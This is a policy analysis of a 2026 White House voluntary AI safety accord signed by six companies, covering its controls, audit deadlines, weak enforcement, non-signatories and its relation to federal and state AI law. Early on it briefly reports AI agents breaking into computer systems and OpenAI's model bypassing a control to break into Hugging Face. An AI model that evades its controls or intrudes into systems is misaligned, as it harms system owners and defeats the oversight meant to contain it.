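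On 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four parts:

- internal controls that track dangerous abilities and can stop a model from launching cyberattacks;
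- a dedicated team to manage those controls;
- an outside auditor to confirm that the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

Deutscher adds that the companies already did several of these things, and that having controls was not enough. OpenAI's model bypassed a control when it broke into Hugging Face.

The other three parts mostly concern who checks whom, an area SaferAI had found particularly weak in companies' published policies. If all six companies keep their commitments, the accord could bring Meta's and SpaceX's practices closer to those of their more careful competitors.

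Meta, a less careful company, had a large part in writing the text. According to news reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. That may have made it easier for everyone to sign, but a text that suits the company with the most catching up to do is unlikely to require much of the most careful ones.

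The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
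| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the summer's incidents.

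Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards, so the auditor may start work with nothing definite to check. The audit has no completion deadline. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own, although the signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on best practices. Researchers found no clear benefit from certification in the chemical industry, even though it had a common standard and a fixed timetable.

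A signatory that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that fails openly might be embarrassed in front of the other five, and the first two deadlines are easy to check because it is clear whether a company has an auditor. The last commits companies to very little, because a company that only has to "aim" to hold a meeting can comply without holding one.

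The government has stronger powers. In June 2026, without a new AI law, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. A signatory might therefore worry about displeasing the government even without a formal penalty, but officials have not said they would use such powers to enforce the accord.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although the head of Microsoft and Amazon's founder both attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Microsoft develops models and also offers customers other companies' models, and Amazon had just released the weights of Ergo for free when the December deadlines came out. No Chinese or European developer signed either. The accord covers the leading American developers, where most of the immediate risk may lie, but leaves out most of the companies that publish model weights.

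### Whether pledges prepare the way for law or delay it

Wildeford defended voluntary commitments by arguing that lawmakers could learn from them. The history of the chemical standards partly supports him. By the time the government wrote its rules, companies had spent several years sorting plants into tiers and assessing them, so officials could adopt a method the industry already understood. The AI laws followed a similar course, and SB 53 would have been much harder to write if no company had published a safety policy.

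Some of the people behind the new accord present it as a first step of this kind. It mentions future "laws or regulations", and Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start.

Others in Washington seem to regard the accord as a substitute for regulation. Basu writes that it makes self-regulation the official response to a series of alarming failures, and reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as if the job were done. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

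Responsible Care's founders had also hoped to prevent costly regulation. Regulation still expanded, but nobody can tell whether stricter rules would have come sooner without the programme.

In AI, the more immediate danger is that a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety policies or independent checks, according to Gallagher. CSIS reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, adopted the main duties in the state laws but would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years.

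On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes its contents. The bill would let the government block a dangerous model, a power that the state laws lack, but only after convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws.

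Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

One can read this as a careful developer trying to impose on its competitors a duty it could not persuade them to accept. That is how a practice is supposed to move from one company into law. But the company can also suggest how much the law should require, and Anthropic has tended to suggest little. Its earlier proposal for a transparency law and the Seoul commitments were the lightest of the nine that CSIS compared, and Anthropic's proposal was the only one that did not require developers to protect models from theft.

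If a federal law set a minimum standard, SpaceX and Meta would have to meet it, and Illinois could keep its required outside evaluations. If the law instead set a maximum and overrode state laws, those evaluations could disappear, and developers would again decide whether to let outsiders check their work.
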